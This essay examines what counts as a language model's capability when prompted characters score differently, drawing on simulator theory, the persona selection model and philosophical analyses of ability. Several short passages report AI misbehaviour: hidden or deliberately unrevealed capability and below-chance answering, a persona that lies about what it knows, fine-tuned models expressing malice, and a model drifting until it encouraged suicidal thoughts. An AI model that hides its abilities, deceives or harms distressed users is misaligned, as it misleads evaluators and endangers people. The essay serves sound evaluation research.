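# What counts as a language model's capability when different prompted characters perform differently

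## Weights, characters and three measures of capability

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned about language and the world. Claims that a model "can" or "cannot" do something, such as pass a bar exam or find a bug, are nearly always based on a test score. That score depends on both the weights and the prompt, the text before the question, so the same weights may score quite differently with a different prompt.

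Suppose someone asks the same set of weights three times at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. The answers here are invented, but they resemble those chatbots give. The first prompt introduces Tom, aged six, talking to his teacher, and Tom says that water always boils at a hundred degrees. The second prompt contains only the question, and the ordinary assistant replies that the temperature is about 70 °C, since the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level. The third prompt introduces a physical chemist, who calculates 71 °C from the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which links boiling point to pressure, and adds that the value varies slightly with the weather. An examiner who saw only Tom's answer would mark the model wrong, even though the same weights gave correct answers under the other two prompts.

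"The model's capability" could mean the success rate of the assistant that answers by default, the best success rate that any prompt elicits, or the competence in the weights, whether or not any prompt elicits it. These can differ by a lot, and a safety assessment may need a different measure from a product comparison.

### How a prompt selects a character

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. To write a reply, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of mostly human writing and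 adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is a base model.

Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution. Predicting the next digits requires a grasp of long multiplication. Similarly, continuing a speech by Barack Obama involves modeling Obama, and continuing a forum thread involves modeling the people arguing in it. A character (often called a "persona" or "simulacrum" in papers) is the speaker whose words the model produces in a given context.

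A rough formula shows what the prompt does. Write c for a character. Then

P(next token | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next token | text, c),

with the sum running over all the characters who might be speaking. The sentence about Tom gives nearly all the weight to small boys, and what small boys say about boiling points then settles the answer. A vaguer prompt leaves a mixture. Suppose the text makes it 30% likely that the speaker is a child who gets such questions right 5% of the time, and 70% likely that the speaker is an adult who gets them right 95% of the time. The right answer then appears with probability 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.68. That 68% is nobody's skill. It mixes how good each speaker is with how clearly the prompt picked one out.

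The formula describes outputs and does not require the network to contain a list of characters. Shanahan and colleagues expressly take no position on whether it does. They use the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then asks what the object is. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that is equally consistent with all its earlier answers. The chatbot had never settled on one object, and its answers had only narrowed the set of candidates. In their account, a conversation narrows the set of possible characters in the same way.

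Anthropic's *assistant axis* paper recorded the internal activity associated with 275 character types, from editor and jester to oracle and ghost, in three models with public weights.

A base model can serve as a crude chatbot if the developer puts a script in front of the user's words, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would say. One early recipe that Marks and colleagues mention used fourteen sample conversations. Developers now also change the weights in post-training. They train the network on example dialogues, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated kinds of response more probable. The default assistant is the character that answers after post-training when nobody has asked for another.

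### Simulator theory and its bound

The pseudonymous researcher janus set out simulator theory in 2022, mainly with GPT-3 in mind, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. The theory separates the predictor (the "simulator") from the characters it produces (the "simulacra"), and compares them to the laws of physics and the things that move according to those laws. The same laws govern a pupil who fails an exam and a pupil who passes it, so a failure is evidence about the pupil rather than the laws. Janus complained that people who see one prompt fail wrongly attribute the failure to the network.

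According to janus, a network trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". The upper bound exists because describing a character as a great mathematician in the prompt does not supply a proof that the network's computation cannot find. There is no lower bound because predicting a weak pupil accurately means predicting the pupil's errors, and a better predictor should do this better. So if some character reliably solves new problems, the weights must support solving them, but a character's failure is very little evidence about the network's upper limit, since strong and weak networks can both simulate a weak pupil.

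The claim assumes that training produced a network whose outputs track its best predictions, and it describes what such a network could do in principle. Experiments are needed to find out how far an actual model's score drops when a prompt asks for a weak character. The theory also provides no way to measure "power", so it can't be used to locate the ceiling it proposes.

A network cannot always predict text by re-enacting, step by step, the process that wrote it, although the word "simulator" suggests that it does. Some web pages print a hash (a scrambled code computed from a message) and then the message. The writer started from the message, but a network that reads from left to right would have to undo the scrambling to predict it, which is far harder than anything the writer did. The upper bound on capability is therefore set by what the network can compute, not by the skill of the people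 in the training data, and it could lie above or below the ability of the best of them.

### Why a benchmark can miss the ceiling

Janus concluded that no question-and-answer benchmark is guaranteed to reach the upper limit of what a predictor can do, and did not expect one to. A benchmark's fixed wording selects one of a vast number of configurations that would attempt the task. A base model's training rewarded likely continuations, so nothing in that training makes correctness the aim under that wording. The likely continuation of a question may be a wrong answer or another question. As evidence, janus cited cases where changing the prompt alone had changed GPT-3's scores. In one, changing the order of the worked examples shifted accuracy by up to 30%.

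A year earlier, the blogger nostalgebraist had made a related complaint in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end. nostalgebraist calls this "ecological evaluation" and observes that prompting a base model offers no equivalent of the food. On this view, much of a base model's task is "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now", so a low score may mean only that the prompt didn't make clear what the tester wanted.

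nost also noticed a bias that runs the other way, and it is the subtler of the two. Larger models are better at guessing which task a prompt describes. When a larger model beats a smaller one on a prompted test, part of the gain may be better guessing, and people tend to credit all of it to the task itself. Prompting can thus understate what each model is able to do while overstating how much ability grew between them.

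nost relies on results from the original GPT-3 paper. When prompted with up to about a hundred solved examples, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older network some 500 times smaller. Fine-tuning is further training of existing weights on a comparatively small dataset. Either prompting failed to bring out most of GPT-3's capability, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little. nost first wrote that nobody knew which was true. A later note in the same post partly retracts this, because P-tuning, a method that trains a prompt made of numbers instead of words, had by then made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size. That result favours the first explanation, though nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

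nost's remedy was to train: fine-tune the network, or keep the weights frozen and train a small component on top. A purist can object that fine-tuning may add the ability it was supposed to reveal. nost's reply is that adjusting only the bias terms, a small class of weights that in effect turn existing patterns up or down, brings the benefits of full fine-tuning. The reply has some force, but it does not show that every light training run is innocent. There is an opposite worry too, since a training method can fail to reach an ability that the weights do hold, and then even the food in the maze gives too low a figure.

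These arguments date from 2021 and 2022 and concern base models. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers now rewards models for being right, at least when the default assistant works on tasks resembling the training problems. The arguments are somewhat weaker in those cases. They remain stronger for unfamiliar tasks and for any character that post-training did not reward for being right.

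### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues describe the persona selection model on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their account, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. They do not claim the idea as their own and cite janus among its sources.

The mechanism works like the updating of a belief. Pre-training leaves a spread of hypotheses about what the assistant in a dialogue is like: helpful, rude, careless, expert. Each training example pairs an input x with a desired output y. Hypotheses under which the assistant would say y gain weight and the others lose it, so that after many examples

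P(c | training) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × …

The result is still a distribution, and the prompt narrows it further in each conversation. The account explains some odd findings well. For example, networks trained to write insecure code when the user asked for ordinary code also express malice in unrelated conversations. On this account, they do so because the training examples were evidence of a malicious speaker.

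If this is right, the default assistant's score depends partly on which character post-training selected. A base model's training data contains both good and bad code, and bad code is often the more likely continuation. Training the model to write good code can raise its score a great deal while adding little new ability. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can add some abilities. For example, no character in the pre-training data used Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network learned it after pre-training. They report mixed evidence on how much is new in general. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

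A wrong answer is also ambiguous on this account, because the transcript alone doesn't show whether the error comes from the character or from the network. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too. Marks and colleagues suspect that when chatbots miscount the letters in a word, the error is usually like the author's own mistake, a limit of the network rather than a trait of the assistant. Tom's answer about Everest is like the deliberate error.

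They leave open how complete the account is, including whether the default assistant draws on everything the weights hold or only on what the network represents the assistant as knowing. An appendix shows how these could differ. Suppose a base model has learned two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Post-training then rewards knowledgeable answers in general but also rewards denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to produce an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, whose denial is truthful, whenever the Olympics come up. In both cases the model would score zero on a test about the Olympics, even though the weights still hold the results.

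*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tests a version of this idea on an open model from Alibaba. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 believes some falsehood and explicitly calling it false. If the model predicts what its character would say, it should repeat the falsehood when the prompt names the speaker as Qwen3 and avoid it when the prompt names the speaker as Claude. This mostly happened, to a moderate degree, for harmless errors about obscure biochemistry. It happened much less for errors that could hurt a user, and not at all when the documents were in the prompt instead of the training data.

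In a further experiment, they taught the model facts from 2025 along with the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. The model then declined to answer, citing its cutoff date, 5% of the time when the prompt named it Qwen3, 2% when the prompt named it Claude, and 17% when the prompt asked it to role-play Qwen3. The experimenters conclude that the model behaves mostly as an assistant with access to all the knowledge in the network, and only to some extent as a prediction of a less informed assistant. They add that the prompt naming Qwen3 may have worked as an instruction. In this one mid-sized model, then, the default assistant's supposed ignorance suppressed only a little of the knowledge in the weights, and an explicit request to play the part suppressed more.

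The default assistant can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the paper behind the map of 275 character types, reports that post-training moves a model into one region of the space of characters but tethers it there only loosely. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that region until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. This example concerns conduct and doesn't show that test scores drift in the same way, but it is still a reason for evaluators to report at what point in a conversation they measured "the default".

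### Three measures

Let S(w, c, T) be the success rate of a model with weights w, prompted to speak as character c, on a stated set of tasks T. For a written test, S is the chance that a sampled answer is right, averaged over the questions. The tools, the grading and the number of attempts stay the same throughout. Each prompt defines a separate character c, even when two prompts describe the same person in different words.

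Default performance is S(w, a, T), where a is the default assistant.

Best elicited performance is the maximum of S(w, c, T) over a stated set of prompts C, with the weights unchanged. More generally, elicitation means searching for the conditions under which a model performs best, using prompts, settings or light training.

Latent competence is what the weights can support, measured through light interventions on them. Let I be a stated set of interventions, such as fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, and let i(w) be the weights after intervention i. The measure is the maximum of S(i(w), a, T) over I. The interventions must draw on existing ability without teaching the task. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring this, because the formula gives the same result whether the ability was already there or was taught.

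An invented example gives the measures some numbers. A model sits a test of 500 questions.

| Condition | Quantity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted as a novice | S at one weak character, none of the three measures | 41% |
| No character requested | Default performance | 72% |
| Best of 50 prompts | Best elicited performance over those 50 | 76% |
| Lightly fine-tuned | Latent competence over the interventions tried | 84% |

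The first two rows involve no search, while the last two depend on what the evaluator searched. If a 51st prompt scores 79%, best elicited performance becomes 79% although the model has not changed. Enlarging C or I can raise the maximum but never lower it, so each figure is a lower bound on what a wider search would find. In *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, Kulveit (2024) similarly writes that evaluations of the default character give only a lower bound on how much self-awareness and awareness of being in a test the underlying predictor can support, because nobody optimised that character to show as much of either as possible.

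Both measures become useless if their sets are too broad. If C may contain a prompt that includes the answer key, best elicited performance is 100%. If I may contain a year of training, latent competence covers whatever the network could ever learn. Either figure is therefore meaningful only when reported with its set. The report also needs to state where the line between C and I falls, because some methods could go in either. P-tuning, for example, leaves the weights unchanged, as a prompt does, but it finds its string of numbers by training on examples, so an evaluator could reasonably put it in C or I.

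The maximum is also biased upward when the prompt is chosen and scored on the same questions. With 500 questions, a true success rate of 72% has a standard error of about 2 points, since √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500) ≈ 0.02. If all 50 prompts had that same true rate and their errors were independent, the highest score would be, on average, about 2.25 standard errors too high, at 76.5%, and the evaluator would report a gain from prompting where there was none. Prompts tried on the same questions share some of their error, so the real bias is usually smaller. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as was done for the 76% in the table.

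The best single character can also achieve less than all the characters do between them. Shanahan and colleagues say that a simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of its simulacra. On a test with one chemistry question and one history question, a chemist character might get only the first right and a historian character only the second. Each scores 50%, so the maximum over characters is 50%, even though the weights supported a right answer to both questions. Picking the best character separately for each question would give 100%, but this would also count every lucky guess as competence if the evaluator picked after seeing the answers. The definitions here use the single best prompt for all of T.

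The three figures need not fall in the order shown in the table. Default performance cannot exceed best elicited performance if C includes the default prompt, and it cannot exceed latent competence if I includes leaving the weights unchanged. But a well-chosen prompt may produce better performance than poorly done fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measured and the performance that better elicitation would reach. An evaluator who reported 72% here has left a gap of at least 12 points, and trying the 50 prompts would have closed only 4 of them.

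Strictly, the 84% was measured on i(w), a network whose weights differ slightly from the ones under test. Whether the original model can reach 84% depends on what "can" means.

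## What it means to say that a model can do something

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge inside a system that underlies an ability, from performance, which is how the system behaves on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 for speakers of a language, and in 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student may pass an exam by cheating without knowing the subject, or know the subject but panic and fail.

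Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without saying that a machine "knows" things. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They point out that researchers apply this distinction almost entirely to language models' successes, asking whether a model that does well memorised the answers. Few ask whether something prevented a model that does badly from using an ability it has. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers have a respectable motive, which is to restrain people who see human minds in chatbots, but they still consider the habit a bias.

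Several things can keep a model from showing what it can do. The format of a test may add a task of its own. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, an experimenter can ask it which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank did both in 2024, and the probabilities often gave the better result. Too little computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model can refine its internal state for more or fewer steps before it answers. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more. Mechanisms inside a network can also interfere with each other. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic had formed a general method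 while memorised answers were still spoiling their results on new sums.

Of the cases that Millière and Rathkopf mention, the closest to a weak character is the mirror test from animal research. An experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether the animal tries to remove the mark when it sees its reflection. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark. Similarly, when a network is prompted to play a six-year-old, nothing in the situation calls for the right answer.

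An evaluator who wants to excuse a model's failure can usually find a reason, however, most easily by discounting the hard part of the task. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly without a software tool. Whether this reply works depends on whether counting is part of the ability to solve analogies. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a demand is independent in this way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes the modest claim, which seems right, that one isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capacity for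 which there is otherwise good evidence.

### The Codex definition

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. Codex produced more bugs when the code in its prompt contained bugs. Chen and colleagues wanted to say that Codex therefore sometimes writes worse code than it can, so they needed a definition of "can".

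Under one definition, a model is capable of a task X if it has the capacity, "possibly latent", to perform X. One way to show this is to get the model to perform X through prompt engineering, fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, "model surgery", or some other technique that uses existing capabilities without adding new ones. The other way is to show that the model is capable of a task Y that it could not solve without doing X. For example, a model that reliably translates French recipes must be able to tell the French words for salt and sugar apart, even if it gives silly answers when asked about those words directly.

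Inferring that a model can do X because it can do Y requires knowing how it does Y, which is easy to get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many local patterns that each handled a narrow range of numbers. Inferring from their correct sums that these models had a general method of addition would have been a mistake.

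Each condition is sufficient for a model to count as capable, but Chen and colleagues give no necessary conditions. Their definition can therefore show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, however many prompts fail. It also doesn't settle how to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability from fine-tuning that teaches it, since the small quantity of data is only a rough guide. Chen and colleagues use "capable" to define when a model is misaligned with its user, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this definition of misalignment has "various problems and subtleties".

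### Queries, conditions and reliability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) develops a fuller account from the philosophical literature on human abilities. It analyses sentences of the form "M is able to do X", where M is a model and X is an activity such as adding two-digit numbers.

To test the claim that a model can do X, an evaluator must first decide what counts as doing X. This decision determines the queries, which are particular occasions for doing X, and a success condition for each. For addition, a query is a pair of numbers such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. A prompting strategy turns each query into an input that the model can read, for instance by putting the numbers into the template "What is x + y?". The strategy can be any function from queries to inputs, so it could also put the numbers into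 a scene where Tom, aged six, does his homework.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They count everything else that affects the output as a background condition, including the prompting strategy, the method of sampling tokens, any hidden instructions from the developer, and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. They include the tokenizer even though the network was trained with a particular one, and they cite an experiment in which a different way of cutting up the input significantly improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

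They do not define abilities by benchmarks. A benchmark uses one set of queries and one way of marking, which may not suit the use people have in mind, and most abilities have no benchmark. The marking alone can mislead. After an update, GPT-4 formatted its code differently and the automatic marking couldn't handle the change, so the model seemed to have got worse at a coding task.

A model has an ability only if it succeeds reliably over many queries, so a right or wrong answer to one query under one set of conditions doesn't settle whether it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM might give any answer that a language model has ever given. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the probability that it matches a particular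 ten-token answer is 1 in 50,000¹⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷, which is not zero. If one success were enough, UNIFORM would be able to prove theorems. How reliable the success must be depends on the activity, since even one success may be too many when the activity is producing hate speech.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines reliability more exactly, using the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly. The model has the capability for problems where this probability is at least some threshold δ, and problems where it is below a tiny value ε are effectively impossible for it. If δ were one half, a problem that the model solves once in fifty attempts would fall into neither group.

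The simple protocol also ignores the difference between competence and performance. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may misjudge them in a dim room, but nobody would say that he loses the ability when the light goes and regains it when someone opens the curtains. An evaluator should therefore try several sets of conditions. That leads to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they believe most machine-learning practitioners hold without stating it:

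A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries.

The orthodox analysis is close to best elicited performance with a pass mark. The main difference is that it allows any conditions, while best elicited performance is limited to a stated set of prompts.

### Right answers that do not count

That freedom causes trouble. Consider the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that replies "57" has given the right answer, but hardly anyone would take this as evidence that it can add. The same is true if the model is told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to output 57.

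The orthodox analysis can count a model as able to add even when the prompting strategy does the addition. A prompting strategy may be any function from queries to inputs, so it can compute each sum and send the model "Whatever I ask, output" followed by the result. The model then gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. This meets the reply, which a defender of the analysis might make, that neither prompt gives reliable success because the instruction to output 57 produces wrong answers to almost every other sum.

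This problem also occurs in practice, in more ordinary forms. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that three crude rules could explain much of its score. One rule was to answer "yes" whenever the sentences shared enough words. BERT did worse on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could tell causes from effects and found that it had memorised most of a standard dataset used to test this.

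Harding and Sharadin's remedy is an old idea about human ability, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Their conditional analysis of model abilities runs as follows:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, this conditional holds reliably across the queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds in doing X.

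For short, they say that the model "tries" to do X, but their account doesn't depend on whether this is trying in the human sense. A model that tries to add can still get the wrong answer. If it gets the right answer without trying to add, the evaluator learns nothing about its ability to add.

An output is directed at X if it changes when the evaluator alters something in the input that matters to X, and stays the same when the evaluator alters something that doesn't. If X is addition, for example, the output should change when the numbers change but not when the question is rephrased.

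| Prompt | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum alone | Changes to 58 | Stays at 57 | Yes |
| Told to output 57 | Stays at 57 | Stays at 57 | No |
| Told to output a random number | Varies | Varies | No |

The evaluator can test a rival explanation in the same way. If the output is directed at repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number to 58 should change the output, but replacing "output" with "say" should not.

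### The protocol and a worked example

The definition leads to a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run the model on every query under each set.
4. Using a test fixed in advance, discard the outputs that are not directed at X.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, conclude that it can do X. Otherwise conclude that it cannot.

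With the best of 50 prompts, the invented model answered 380 of 500 questions correctly, or 76%. Suppose that 40 of the 120 it got wrong were refusals, because the questions mentioned toxic chemicals. A refusal stays the same when the evaluator changes the numbers in the question, so it doesn't count as an attempt. That leaves 460 attempts, of which 380, or 83%, succeeded. If "reliably" means at least 80%, the model passes on the conditional analysis and fails on the orthodox one.

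The procedure is most open to abuse at the discarding step. An evaluator who dismissed every wrong answer as a non-attempt would find every model infallible. To prevent this, Harding and Sharadin require a test for non-attempts that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. They also warn that the conclusion weakens as more outputs are discarded. If a model attempted only 12 of the 500 questions and got them all right, that would be weak evidence of capability.

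Testing cannot fully establish that a model lacks an ability. By the definition, a model lacks an ability only if no conditions would bring it out, but an evaluator tries only some conditions. When an evaluator reports that a model "cannot" do something, this means that the model did not do it under the conditions tried.

Separating attempts from successes helps explain what common techniques do. On Harding and Sharadin's account, solved examples in the prompt mainly affect whether the model attempts the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, mostly makes it attempt harmful tasks less often, without changing how well it would do if it tried. As evidence, Harding and Sharadin note that this training changes the weights little and that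 a small amount of further fine-tuning undoes it.

### Limits of the account, and other definitions

Harding and Sharadin discuss a hypothetical case that their analysis handles badly. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get hate speech out of the model. Most people would say the model had lost the ability to produce it. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and under their analysis it would then still have the ability. Philosophers have known about this problem with "would if they tried" since the 1960s. One repair Harding and Sharadin consider is to also require that something the model would have to do is "practically available" to it. For a network that only produces text, they measure availability by how probable the relevant text is.

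The repair also matters for characters. If post-training left no prompt that could bring out a competent chemist, then under the repaired analysis the model could no longer do chemistry, even if a little fine-tuning would bring the chemist back. The model's best elicited performance would be low even though its latent competence was still high.

Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge that their perturbation test is only one way to apply the definition, and often an inadequate one. It cannot distinguish between two activities that always produce the same behaviour. It also requires some changes to the input that matter to the task and some that don't, and for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change matters. Behavioural evidence may never be enough to determine which explanation is best, especially in a system so unlike a person. They think evaluators will sometimes have to examine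 the network's internal states.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) accepts the conditional definition. Other recent work defines capability without mentioning attempts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failed item is not enough to diagnose a weakness, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the marking software may have misread the answer. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. That paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

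Averaging works well for random errors, but a weak character's errors are consistent. Tom gives the same wrong answer about Everest however his teacher phrases the question, so under a definition based on stable patterns, this counts as a stable inability. Anyone using that definition needs a further reason to leave Tom out of the average.

Whether the invented model can score 80% depends on the definition. For the average, this example assumes that prompts similar to the default one also score about 72%.

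| Definition | Can it score 80%? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | 84% after light fine-tuning, if that taught it nothing new |
| Orthodox analysis | Not on the prompts tried | 76% with the best prompt |
| Harding and Sharadin | Yes | 83% of attempts succeeded |
| *The Master Key Hypothesis* | No | About 72% on average |

Harding and Sharadin would not attribute the 84% to the original model, because in their view fine-tuning produces a second model. If the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, they accept the result as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. Reporting the 84% this way seems better than giving a plain yes or no.

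### Is the wrong answer imitation or inability?

Tom, a six-year-old character, says that water boils at a hundred degrees on the summit of Everest. On the conditional analysis, the obvious reading is that the output is aimed at sounding like a six-year-old rather than at getting the physics right, so it is no evidence that the weights lack the physics. An experimenter can test this reading. If it is correct, the answer should change when the prompt makes Tom sixteen, but not when his teacher rephrases the question.

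Tom's answer also fails the perturbation test, but for a poor reason. If the teacher asks about the shore of the Dead Sea, where the air pressure is higher than at ordinary sea level, Tom still says a hundred. The evaluator discards his answer because it doesn't change with the air pressure. But a network that had really learned that water boils at a hundred degrees everywhere would answer the same way. The evaluator would discard its answers too, and would never discover the network's mistake. An evaluator who uses the test as Harding and Sharadin state it can therefore mistake ignorance for not trying whenever the ignorance produces one fixed answer.

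An older pupil raises the opposite problem. Suppose the prompt introduces Priya, aged fifteen, who remembers that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain but subtracts too little, and says 85 °C for Everest. Her answers vary with altitude and stay the same when the question is rephrased, so by the perturbation test they are genuine but wrong attempts at the physics. Yet the prompt asked for a fifteen-year-old, and imitation explains her errors just as well as Tom's.

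The evaluator has to keep the speaker fixed during the test, as one of the background conditions. If the evaluator instead varied the speaker, as a detail that doesn't matter to the physics, they could replace Priya with a chemist, see the answer change and conclude that Priya's answer was directed at something else. But replacing the chemist with Priya also changes the chemist's correct answer, so the test would reject correct answers from any model that can play more than one part.

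Priya's mistakes don't show that the model lacks the capability, because a different part of the definition requires only that it succeed under *some* set of conditions. It succeeds under the chemist prompt, and no number of failures under a novice prompt changes that. Whether a wrong answer was imitation therefore matters most when no character is known to succeed and the evaluator has only failures to interpret.

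Errors that a model makes by imitating a speaker should become rarer as the described speaker gets older or better educated, and should resemble the errors that real people of that kind make. An error that persists across speakers suggests that the network itself is the source, which is how Marks and colleagues interpret the miscounting of letters. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, attributes the miscounting to common tokenizers, which feed the network chunks of several letters at a time.

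A small theorem in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states that if a model cannot distinguish two questions, and no answer is right for both, it must get at least one wrong. Suppose a network is asked for the boiling point of water at the summit of Everest and at base camp, where it is higher, at over 80 °C. If the network cannot tell the two places apart, it will get at least one answer wrong, even when prompted to answer as a chemist. A test that includes both questions will therefore reveal any model too coarse to distinguish them. But a model that can distinguish them may still fail, because it may not use the difference.

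A score far below chance can be evidence of ability. On 500 questions with four options each, guessing gives 125 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If a novice character got only 60 right, one explanation would be that the network identifies the right option and avoids it. Avoiding the right option requires finding it, so by the Codex definition the model would be capable of finding it. This inference is safe only if the wrong options are no more attractive than the right one to someone who doesn't know the answer. Examiners often base wrong options on popular mistakes, and a network that had learned only those mistakes would also score below chance.

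The same information can lead to success or failure. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) gives the example of visitors using a map of Toronto. A visitor who holds the map the right way round and follows it will reliably reach their destination. A visitor with the same map who aligns it backwards and makes only half the turns it indicates will reliably get lost. Similarly, a network playing a novice might use the correct boiling point to choose a wrong value close to it.

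The model could also skip the physics and reproduce what children tend to say, so a network that had never learned any physics could play Tom perfectly. A failure that we read as imitation therefore doesn't show whether the model has the ability. Evidence of ability has to come from a success elsewhere or from inside the network.

Chen and colleagues raise another possibility, that a strange prompt may disrupt the network so that it cannot produce good output after that prompt, although it can after others. This differs from both imitation and a general lack of ability. They thought it was unlikely to explain much of Codex's buggy code, because its training code contained plenty of bugs. Small children talking about science are not rare in training text either, but the elaborate characters some experimenters invent may be. An evaluator could check by writing a second prompt that is just as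 long and odd but describes a competent speaker. If the score falls there too, the strangeness is probably responsible.

### What has the ability?

Chen and colleagues attribute abilities to the model, as do Harding and Sharadin. The linguist Milička thinks this is at best shorthand. Building on simulator theory, he calls the network the substrate and attributes abilities to the entities it simulates. Assessing a network always involves having it simulate something, since even an empty prompt sets up a simulation. Saying that a language model can do something therefore means that "we have found an entity based on this model that can", and saying that it cannot means only that we have not found one.

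Milička applies this to one of his own papers, whose title said that language models can downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the character they simulate. On his view, the same network can run entities with different abilities, and Tom is as bad at physics as he appears to be, so neither the network nor Tom is downplaying anything. Milička also complains that academic papers use the name "ChatGPT" in three senses: the default character that users meet on the website, that character's whole technical basis including the web interface, and the underlying network alone. A claim about what ChatGPT can do may be true in one sense and false in another.

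His account of "can" is almost the orthodox analysis in other words. He requires an entity that succeeds, while the orthodox analysis requires conditions in which the model succeeds. For most purposes, the same claims are true on both accounts, but the accounts differ about what those claims describe. The difference matters when a character moves from one network to another. "Sydney" was the default character of an early Microsoft chatbot. Conversations with it ended up on the internet, and Milička says that later networks trained on them can simulate it again. Abilities can't belong to the character alone, because Sydney would then have the same abilities on every network. A weak network told to play an expert physicist will still get the physics wrong.

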